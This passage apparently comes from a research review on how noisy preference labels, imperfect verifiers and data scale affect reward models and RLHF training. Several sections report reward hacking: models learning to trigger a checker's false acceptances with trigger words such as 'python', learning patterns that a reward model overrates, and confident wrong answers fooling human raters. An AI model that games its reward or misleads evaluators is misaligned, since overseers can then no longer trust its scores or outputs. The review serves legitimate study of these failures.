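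Accuracy also fell more on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which the average doesn't show. When three quarters of the ratings were random, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.87 on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions and from 0.73 to 0.55, not much better than guessing, on its difficult chat questions.

Shifted ratings did little harm, even when the researchers shifted all of them. The small differences in that column follow no clear trend and are probably due to chance. A shift can turn "better" into "slightly better" or "significantly better", or turn a slight preference into a tie and vice versa, but it never reverses a preference. The shifts go up as often as down, so they average out as other random errors do, although the paper calls them systematic.

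Consistent exaggeration would probably be harmless too, because this reward model learns from the data how large a score gap corresponds to each rating. If every annotator exaggerated by one step, the fitted gaps would adjust. The difference between Scale AI's emphatic annotators and Translated's hedging ones may therefore matter little to a reward model trained this way. But this adjustment can't correct for annotators who consistently prefer the wrong answer, for example because it is longer. The researchers did not test that kind of error.

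### Losses in the trained language model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report that raising the label error rate by 10 percentage points can cut the trained language model's win rate by 30 points.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labeled the pairs using the gold scores, added errors to the labels, and trained the language model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue.

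The 30-point drop occurred only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below an error rate of 30%, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. The two studies therefore agree better than their headline results suggest. Losses are modest at first and become steep as the error rate approaches 50%, the rate expected from random labels. Afsharrad and colleagues' result with half the ratings random falls in the range where losses are modest, because it corresponds to an error rate of about 25%.

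Win rate exaggerates the late drop in quality. Suppose the gap in quality between the two models' answers is normally distributed across prompts. If the trained model's average lead shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 1.5, its win rate falls from 98% to 93%. If the lead shrinks from 0.5 to zero, the win rate falls from 69% to 50%. The same loss of quality therefore lowers the win rate much more when the trained model's lead is small.

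Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger KL penalty did not protect the model from errors in the labels and sometimes made the results worse. This may be because random errors already give the KL penalty more relative weight.

Even a large improvement in a reward model may make little difference to the model it is used to train if that training is very short. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flipped 20% of the labels in several datasets and developed a method that ignores labels that conflict with those of similar answers. On a safety dataset, the method cut the reward model's squared error by 36% compared with ordinary training. They then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B for 20 steps of reinforcement learning. The share of safe responses to one set of harmful requests was 72.7% with the ordinary reward model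 and only slightly higher, 74.5%, with the improved one. Longer training could have widened the difference, since it gives a model more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

Some learning methods are also far more sensitive to label errors than others. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) found in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that, in simulated control tasks, error rates of up to 20% cut the final performance of some existing methods by as much as 73% on particular datasets. Their method, which rewards behavior for resembling the preferred examples as a group instead of fitting each comparison, stayed stable up to 20%, though every method performed worse at 40%. The tasks did not involve language models, so the results are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a chat assistant.

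Gao, Alon and Metzler compared errors that were equally likely on every pair with two kinds that clustered on pairs of nearly equal quality, and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall error rate. This result is harder to reconcile with theory, because mistakes on near-ties should do less harm. At high rates the three kinds become similar, because reaching 45% requires so much noise that even pairs with a clear winner are often mislabeled, but that does not explain the result at 20%.

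The kind of error did affect whether the researchers could repair the data by keeping only pairs with a large gap between the two gold scores. When errors clustered on near-ties, this filter improved the trained model even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with uniform flips, which were just as common among the remaining pairs. A developer using this method would need a substitute for the gold scores.

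### How many labels in public datasets are wrong

A developer needs to estimate the error rate of real preference data to know which part of the curve applies. Pan and colleagues estimated it for five public datasets with Cleanlab, which flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which is based on votes by Reddit users. AI models labeled UltraFeedback and part of PKU-SafeRLHF, and people supplied the other labels.

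These figures measure how predictable the labels are, not the share that an expert would reject. Annotators who all make the same mistake produce predictable labels, so a low figure doesn't rule out systematic error. A high figure may reflect a poor classifier, since one that had learned nothing would contradict about half of the labels in a balanced dataset. The researchers list twice as many labels for HH-RLHF as it has pairs, which suggests that they judged each answer separately. If so, the program may have flagged many good answers that had lost to better ones.

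Gao, Alon and Metzler put the error rate of crowdworkers at 19–37%, citing the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. This is misleading too, because those annotators were mostly graduate students and the figures are the rates at which they disagreed with one another. The individual error rate could be much lower, since two people who each err independently 10.6% of the time on a two-way choice will disagree 19% of the time.

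The location of errors may matter more than their number. Pan and colleagues argue that real mistakes are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, but they did not measure this, and their experiments flipped labels at fixed rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of an AI checker that graded answers without seeing the correct one. The checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

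If an experiment flips labels at the same rate on every kind of item, and that rate is below one half, most labels of each kind stay correct. But annotators who share a misconception can mislabel most of the hardest items, where the model probably has the most to learn. Experiments with uniform flips therefore likely underestimate the harm from annotators who lack knowledge, even if they match those annotators' average error rate.

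### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Instead of inventing errors, researchers can let a less capable model make them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in 2023. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

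(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

On language tasks, when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to favor the student's confident predictions over labels that contradicted them. When predicting which chat answers people preferred, the student recovered only about a tenth of the gap with ordinary training. This was the task closest to reward modeling, so the experiment gave little reason to expect a stronger model to correct its annotators' preferences by itself.

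In more recent work, a student model first copied its supervisor's mistakes and then corrected some of them. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to check each step of a mathematical solution. Human labels for these steps are expensive, so developers often generate them automatically. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step is labelled correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. These labels matched human ones only 61–67% of the time. Using a larger model to write the continuations didn't help, because a capable model often corrects an earlier mistake and reaches the right answer anyway, so the faulty step is labelled correct.

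The checker trained on these labels was far too lenient and found only about 13% of the errors in solutions to olympiad-level problems. Using it to choose among eight answers from another model was slightly less accurate than taking the single answer that model would otherwise have given (71.5% correct, compared with 72.7%).

The researchers then corrected the labels in two stages. First, they used an AI judge to find continuations that reached the right answer only by revising the step being labeled, and stopped counting these as evidence that the step was correct. This raised the checker's average score, which combines finding errors with accepting correct solutions, from 30.4 to 44.3. Next, they repeatedly replaced labels that differed sharply from the checker's predictions and retrained it, which raised the score to 57.4. The checker now chose the right answer 75.9% of the time, but a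 majority vote among the eight answers did about as well, at 75.8%.

The order of the stages mattered because a student's own predictions are useful for correcting labels only if most of what it has learned is right, and the first stage removed a large group of errors that were all in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi describe a student without this advantage. Researchers replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model tended to give, then rewarded the model for matching them. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A standard correction for noisy labels failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rate. An arbitrary wrong answer would do less harm, because a model that never gives that answer never receives a reward for it.

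### Faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers allows much cleaner experiments, because a program can check whether code runs correctly and researchers can then add errors to the results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score on 90 other problems from 0.487 to 0.890.

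The main experiment sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of programs. Doing this 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and 30% of the time by 2.0 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the range for the 20% condition runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance fell substantially.

Reversing the results for individual programs did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual reversals lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while group reversals lowered it to 0.891. The training algorithm compares each program with others in its group, so reversing single programs scrambles those comparisons. Reversing a whole group makes the model take one step in exactly the wrong direction, which later steps on the same problem can undo. Few of these runs were repeated,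 so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The researchers drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. This made the feedback easier to learn from than a real checker's, because a test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time. When the researchers replaced the unit tests with an AI judge, the model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, true performance declined after that peak while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller one accepted were less likely to be correct.

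That pattern suggests that false acceptances are worse than false rejections, but one run per judge is not enough to establish this. The researchers also varied the two error rates separately, but this comparison couldn't settle the question. For each group of programs, they chose whether to turn every pass into a fail and whether to turn every fail into a pass. Either change alone gives all the programs in the group the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group, whichever error occurred.

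Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments offer a better comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with a correct checker. When the two error rates added up to 70%, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. The difference is small, but it fits how training works, because a false rejection withholds a reward for something the model should do more often, while a false acceptance rewards something it should do less often.

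False acceptances do much more harm if the model can learn to trigger them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker accepted any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it did not earn enough reward. The damage depended on whether the model happened to produce the trigger and how reliably the trigger worked, so the average error rate at the start of training would not have predicted it.

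Other false acceptances do almost no harm. Incomplete unit tests raised the rewards in one training run by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, apparently because the model found no general way to exploit them. False rejections can do harm. On mathematics problems, a checker that rejected correct answers in unfamiliar formats lowered the final score from 54.5 to 51.8.

### When random rewards improve a model

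Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or became worse. The Qwen result conflicts with the theory of faulty checkers, under which a reward unrelated to correctness should teach a model nothing.

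*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers one explanation for the gains, which is that Qwen's training data contained benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The paper also reports that only correct rewards gave consistent improvements on a newly built benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo. On a different benchmark, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

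Memorization may not fully explain the gains. The training algorithm limits how much each update can change the model, and some researchers think this limit favors habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. A model that concentrates on its most likely answers can score higher without learning anything from the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, some models outside the Qwen family have also improved, so the question remains open.

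A model that improves after training on faulty labels has therefore not necessarily learned from them. To check, researchers need to train another copy on completely random labels and see how much of the improvement remains. In the experiments on preference data, little or no improvement remained. With fully random ratings, Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model was close to guessing, and with half of the labels flipped, Gao, Alon and Metzler's trained model lost more comparisons than it won against the model it started from. The programming experiment is harder to interpret because Plesner and colleagues left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for failing to present the answer as a block of code. Even a model trained on random test results could learn to format its answers properly. Some of the improvement that remained under heavy noise may have come from this penalty, and the researchers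 can't tell from their records how much came from better programming instead.

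## Training experiments that change the amount of data

Adding errors to a fixed dataset shows how much bad labels harm a model, but developers must also decide how much data to collect. They can add example answers, preference pairs, prompts for reinforcement learning, or training steps on the same data, and these differ greatly in price. A model can stop benefiting from more of one while it still benefits from more of another.

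### Telling a ceiling from a slow rise

Researchers usually plot quality against the amount of data on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 1,000 labels to 10,000 equals the distance from 10,000 to 100,000. A straight rising line on this axis means that every tenfold increase adds the same amount of quality. Suppose labels cost a dollar each and every tenfold increase adds two points. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 costs $9,000, the next two points cost $90,000, and the two after that cost $900,000. A developer might sensibly stop, but the model has not reached a ceiling. The law that Aouad and colleagues proposed, √(ln M), also never stops rising, though it flattens slightly even on a logarithmic axis.

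A real ceiling usually produces an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the gain from reinforcement learning with the formula

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the amount of computing, C_mid is the amount that yields half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 33% of its eventual gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 67% at twice C_mid. Each doubling added 17 percentage points, so these three measurements lie on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Extending the line would predict 83%, 100% and 117% after the next three doublings, but the formula gives 80%, 89% and 94%. Measurements from the middle of training therefore can't show whether a ceiling exists, and an estimated ceiling is only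 a forecast unless training came close to it.

Sometimes a model keeps improving but its test score doesn't, because the score is already near the maximum. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that one change to their reward models improved most scores but not the score on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, where accuracy was already above 97%. The models with 7 billion parameters lost at most 0.3 points there, or one of the test's 358 comparisons. Researchers can check for saturation by seeing whether scores still improve on a harder test, or whether any other model scores clearly higher on the same test.

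Accuracy on a test based on people's preferences can level off far below 100%. If people choose the more popular answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts the more popular answer will match only 80% of individual votes. A reward model that levels off at 79% on such a test might look mediocre even though it could gain only about one more percentage point.

### Example answers

The best-known argument for using few examples comes from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They chose 750 of the examples from community websites such as wikiHow and StackExchange, and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge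 in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of more data on a model smaller than its main one. Increasing the number of StackExchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating by about half a point on a six-point scale. This supports careful selection, but ChatGPT rated general helpfulness, and a fluent answer can seem helpful even when it reflects little knowledge. The ratings may have leveled off because the model had learned the style, even if it could still have become more accurate on difficult questions.

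In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx reported that accuracy on objective tests of mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts kept rising as they added examples. A handful of examples taught the model the expected format, but much of the possible improvement in reasoning required more.

The number of examples a model needs for reasoning seems to depend on what it can already do. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on worked solutions to 1,000 problems, selected from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. It solved 50.0% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 53.3% after training on all 59,000 and 36.7% after training on a random 1,000. The competition had only 30 problems, so the difference between the selected set and the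 full dataset was one problem. But in *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues kept improving a model with 7 billion parameters as they increased the number of worked solutions to 1.2 million. The larger model probably needed fewer examples because it already had most of the necessary abilities.

Specialist facts are harder to teach this way. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that a model was slow to learn examples containing facts that were new to it. Once it had learned them, it made more false statements about other things. A pharmacist's example answers may therefore help more when they show the model how to use facts from pretraining than when they contain facts that weren't in its pretraining data.

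Training on examples from one field can also make a model worse in others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model became worse in all the areas they tested outside mathematics. The Qwen model also became worse in many areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, probably because the solutions resembled its own way of reasoning. The researchers used only one dataset size, so the study doesn't show whether fewer examples would have done less damage. But losses this broad are hard to reconcile with the idea that example answers mainly change a model's style.

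### Fifteen million preference pairs

Preference pairs are cheaper than example answers, and votes on public websites are cheaper still. Wang and colleagues collected StackExchange questions and paired answers with different vote totals. An answer's total was its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked had accepted it. This produced about 15 million pairs without paid labeling. They trained reward models of three sizes on the pairs, using each pair once. Throughout training, they measured the loss (the average Bradley-Terry penalty) on tests from other sources.

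| What the test measured | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Choosing answers that are verifiably correct | No improvement | Fell slightly on two of six tests | Fell on all six tests |
| Matching subjective preferences | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The flawed answers were well written but contained factual errors, strayed from the question or left something out. On tests with these answers, loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same percentage. The tests with verifiable answers covered programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. On some of the hardest, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data while the largest model improved. A developer who had tried only the smaller models might have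 concluded that the limit came from the votes when it came from the models' size.

The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but a single drop in one model isn't enough to show this.

The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as well as judgments by trained annotators and by GPT-4. Answer length partly explains why the reward models did not improve on these tests. StackExchange voters tended to prefer longer answers, and early in training the reward models relied on length even more than the voters did. The models picked the winner in about 82% of pairs when the longer answer had won, but in only 57% when the shorter one had won. More data gradually raised the second figure without lowering the first.

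The reward models thus became less biased toward length, but Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 still favored longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model outperformed the middle one on two of the three subjective tests. Even then, more data brought no clear improvement, so other differences in taste may also have mattered.

The point at which more data seemed to stop helping depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues saved copies of the largest reward model at different stages of training and used each to pick the best of 256 answers to a prompt. On AlpacaEval, a test whose AI judge tends to reward long answers, the picks scored highest after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, scores kept improving until about 10 million.

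### Votes from knowledgeable communities

Before choosing StackExchange, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. They also tried a version that used only StackExchange's mathematics board. For two more versions, they removed every pair in which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each version judged correctly.

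| Source of votes | Chatbot Arena votes | Verifiable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 84.9 |

Quora's main problem was probably that many votes went to the worse answer. Bad answers can't explain much of the gap between Quora and StackExchange, because the filtered version of Quora drew on the same pool of answers and scored about as well as StackExchange. StackExchange's advantage doesn't seem to come from its range of topics either, because the mathematics board alone did almost as well on tests mostly about other subjects.

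Wang and colleagues dispute this interpretation, arguing that votes the filter rejects may express genuine preferences and that filtering makes the new reward model copy the old one's preferences. But a model they trained only on pairs where the filter strongly disagreed with the voters learned to prefer wrong answers. It chose the correct answer on the verifiable tests 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The concern about copied preferences is more serious for questions that have no correct answer.

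StackExchange users may know more about the questions they vote on, which would make the comparison strong evidence for the value of knowledgeable feedback. But the site also moderates its content strictly, and the researchers did not measure voters' knowledge on any of the sites. The comparison shows that the choice of community matters a great deal, but it can't separate the effect of users' knowledge from that of the community's rules and habits.

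Training on free votes helped most when it came before training on a smaller, more carefully labeled dataset. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three other preference datasets, with and without training it on StackExchange data first. The scores adjust for length and formatting.

| Second dataset | Pairs | Programming answers, without votes | With votes | Chatbot Arena votes, without votes | With votes |
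|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 75.0 | 79.5 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

With the votes, 7,000 pairs from trained annotators did better on both tests than 100,000 AI-labeled pairs from UltraFeedback without the votes. The benefit nearly disappeared on programming when the second dataset had 800,000 pairs. The datasets also differed in quality and subject, so the table does not show exactly how many free labels are equivalent to one paid label.

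The benefit also carried over to QwQ-32B, a language model the researchers trained with reinforcement learning, using reward models with and without the StackExchange preparation. On their internal tests, the prepared reward model raised the programming score from 56.6 to 64.5 and the creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1. On AlpacaEval, where QwQ-32B already scored 90.9, the prepared reward model added only 0.1.

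Community members vote on answers that other people wrote, while a reward model must score answers from a language model that changes during training. Even more votes therefore can't replace fresh comparisons of the language model's answers, which the theory of overoptimization suggests a developer will need.

### More candidate answers for each pair

Developers can also generate more candidate answers per prompt and have a reward model choose which two to pair, usually the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of candidates per prompt from 5 to as many as 200 and trained four models on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization. The extra candidates brought no lasting improvement, and some models became worse.

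The problem was how the answers were paired, rather than the number of candidates. In a sample of 200, the lowest-scoring answer is likely to be unusually bad. Models trained on pairs containing such extreme answers fitted their training data most closely but did worse on new prompts, which suggests that they had learned distinctions too obvious to be useful. Pairing two good answers was worse still, because the model struggled to tell them apart. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best result came from pairing an answer about two standard deviations above the average score with one about two below it. Its length-adjusted win rate was 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the usual method.

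Xiao and colleagues then chose the better answer in each pair from all the candidates but the worse one from only five. With this rule, more candidates did improve the models, up to a point. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding extremely bad answers probably matters more than hitting an exact target. A reward model supplied all the labels, but a developer who pays people to compare answers must also choose which pairs to show them.

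### More prompts

Some prompts are used to generate the answers a reward model learns from, and others are used to train the language model during reinforcement learning. More varied prompts clearly help the reward model. Aouad and colleagues' experiment could not separate this effect from that of more labels, but Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using mathematics solutions marked as correct or incorrect. They varied either the number of questions, up to 11,000, or the number of solutions per question, from 5 to 40. For the same total number of solutions, having more questions with fewer solutions each produced a better reward model.

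Adding more prompts for reinforcement learning does not always help. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined one million existing prompts with five million new ones. A model with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their tests with the larger collection, the same as with the original million. Its performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

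The reward model caused the problem. It compared each answer with a reference, which was a correct solution where one existed and otherwise the best of several earlier answers. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good, but answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored higher. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that the reward model overrated. Training on these prompts taught the model to produce those patterns.

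They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, about half a million, and added them to the original million. On a harder set of tests, this raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Training first on programming and mathematics brought it to 35.4. Human evaluators also preferred the result, scoring it 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the model trained on the original prompts.

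When the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts, the smaller model's performance fell. They concluded that good prompts are scarce. But a larger share necessarily included prompts with higher scores, on which the reward model was easiest to fool, so the experiment doesn't show that more prompts of the same quality would hurt performance. A developer in this position might gain more from a better reward model than from another million prompts.

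### Feedback from architects

Experiments that increase the amount of expert feedback are rare because each label is expensive. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to design floor plans for apartment buildings. For each building outline, practicing architects rated and ranked four plans, then corrected the best one. The project collected about 10,000 corrected plans for supervised fine-tuning and 90,000 preference pairs for a reward model.

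To see how the benefit grew with more data, the researchers retrained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the first 1,500 examples, the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000. They report that performance generally improved by less with each addition, but also that the largest gains came on reaching 3,000 and 9,000 examples. Since 9,000 was the largest size they tested, the large gain there gives little reason to think the architects' feedback was about to stop helping.

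The researchers warn that the curve mixes the effect of how much feedback was collected with the effect of when it was collected. They retrained the model between rounds, so architects in later rounds corrected better plans. Correcting a nearly good plan might improve the model more than correcting a hopeless one, or it might improve it less because so little changes. Training on random samples of different sizes from all the rounds would separate the two effects.

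Performance leveled off sooner on artificial building outlines than on real ones, probably because the artificial test had little room for improvement. The next table gives the share of outlines for which at least one of five plans passed every automatic check, such as the check for overlapping rooms.

| Stage of training | Real outlines | Artificial outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback from architects | 38.1% | 94.9% |
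| After training on corrected plans | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks only | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with checks and the reward model | 94.0% | 98.3% |

On real outlines, the corrected plans nearly doubled the pass rate, so a few thousand expert examples can be very valuable when a model has trained only on artificial data. The reward model appears to have added little, but automatic checks can't measure whether a layout is pleasant or practical. In direct comparisons, an AI judge preferred plans from models trained with the reward model, at least for the larger models. No one without architectural training labeled the same plans, so the results don't show how much of the benefit required an architect.

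### Longer training

With a learned reward model, extra training often stops helping quite early. Hou and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. Using 16 answers per prompt instead of 4 also helped little, raising the average score on five tests from 52.3 to 53.0 with a small reward model and from 53.5 to 53.6 with a larger one. Switching to the larger reward model while keeping 4 answers per prompt helped more, adding 1.2 points.

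Larger language models also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. The larger model may have had less room to improve, or its answers may have been harder for a smaller reward model to judge. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are the main obstacle to further gains, but did not test this directly.

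Shen and colleagues' results support that suspicion. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks where programs checked the answers. Scores improved for about 2,800 steps on tasks where a model compared answers with a correct solution, and began to fall after about 2,100 steps on tasks where the reward depended only on learned preferences. The tasks differed as well as the rewards, since a program can check code but not a story. Still, we would expect this order if training stops helping once the model has learned to exploit its reward.

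Khatri and colleagues studied how much a model can improve through training when the reward is reliable. They trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, going through the problems repeatedly, and tested them on 1,000 similar problems. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted performance in the second half. In shorter runs, some training choices changed the estimated limit on performance, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

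| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for updating the model | Much higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller model with one sixth of the computing |
| Room for longer answers | Higher ceiling but slower early progress |
| More answers in each update | Higher ceiling but slower early progress |
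| Generating new answers without waiting for each update | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
| Different ways of scaling the rewards | Little effect |

Rounding errors can limit how much a model improves during training. One program generates the answers and another updates the model, and rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The updates depend on the ratio between these probabilities, so tiny differences can disrupt training. A developer who saw progress stall at 0.52 could easily have blamed the data or the model, when more precise calculations would have raised the limit.

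These effects also depended on one another. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. Even reversing the change in arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model, though the change still helped a larger one. Ceilings varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

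The point at which a model seemed to stop improving also depended on the test. With few answers in each update, scores on outside benchmarks leveled off early, while scores on problems like those in training continued to rise. A developer who tracked only the second set of scores would have continued training after it stopped helping on other problems.

Training can raise a model's score without enabling it to solve more kinds of problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 60% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average score for a single attempt rises from 30.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve nearly all of them at least once, while the trained model would solve only half.

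Cheng and colleagues often observed this pattern after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models did better on their first attempt but solved fewer problems given 1,024 attempts. The Qwen model also used an average of 2.7 approaches per question, down from 3.2 before training. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, training raised the success rate both for one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and for 1,024 attempts, from 34.0% to 51.0%.

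They also proved that, over a limited stretch of training, the same learning process can closely follow either an S-shaped curve or a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training problems and test topics than for others. A ceiling estimated from mathematics problems may therefore be a poor guide to how long training will keep improving a model at programming or planning.

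## Experiments on evaluators faced with convincing wrong answers

Random label flips affect every answer equally, but human evaluators may be more likely to accept a mistake in a confident, well-written answer. Training could then teach a model to exploit this weakness. To test this, researchers show people answers whose correctness is known and measure how often they accept the wrong ones (the false positive rate).

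### Assertive answers

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either confidently or cautiously and hid these instructions from the annotators, who were crowdworkers on Prolific. The crowdworkers marked errors in the models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the text was assertive. Crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers were not neutral judges, since they expected this effect.

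A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. A factual error lowered the quality rating much less than a refusal did, so a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score a false answer above a refusal.

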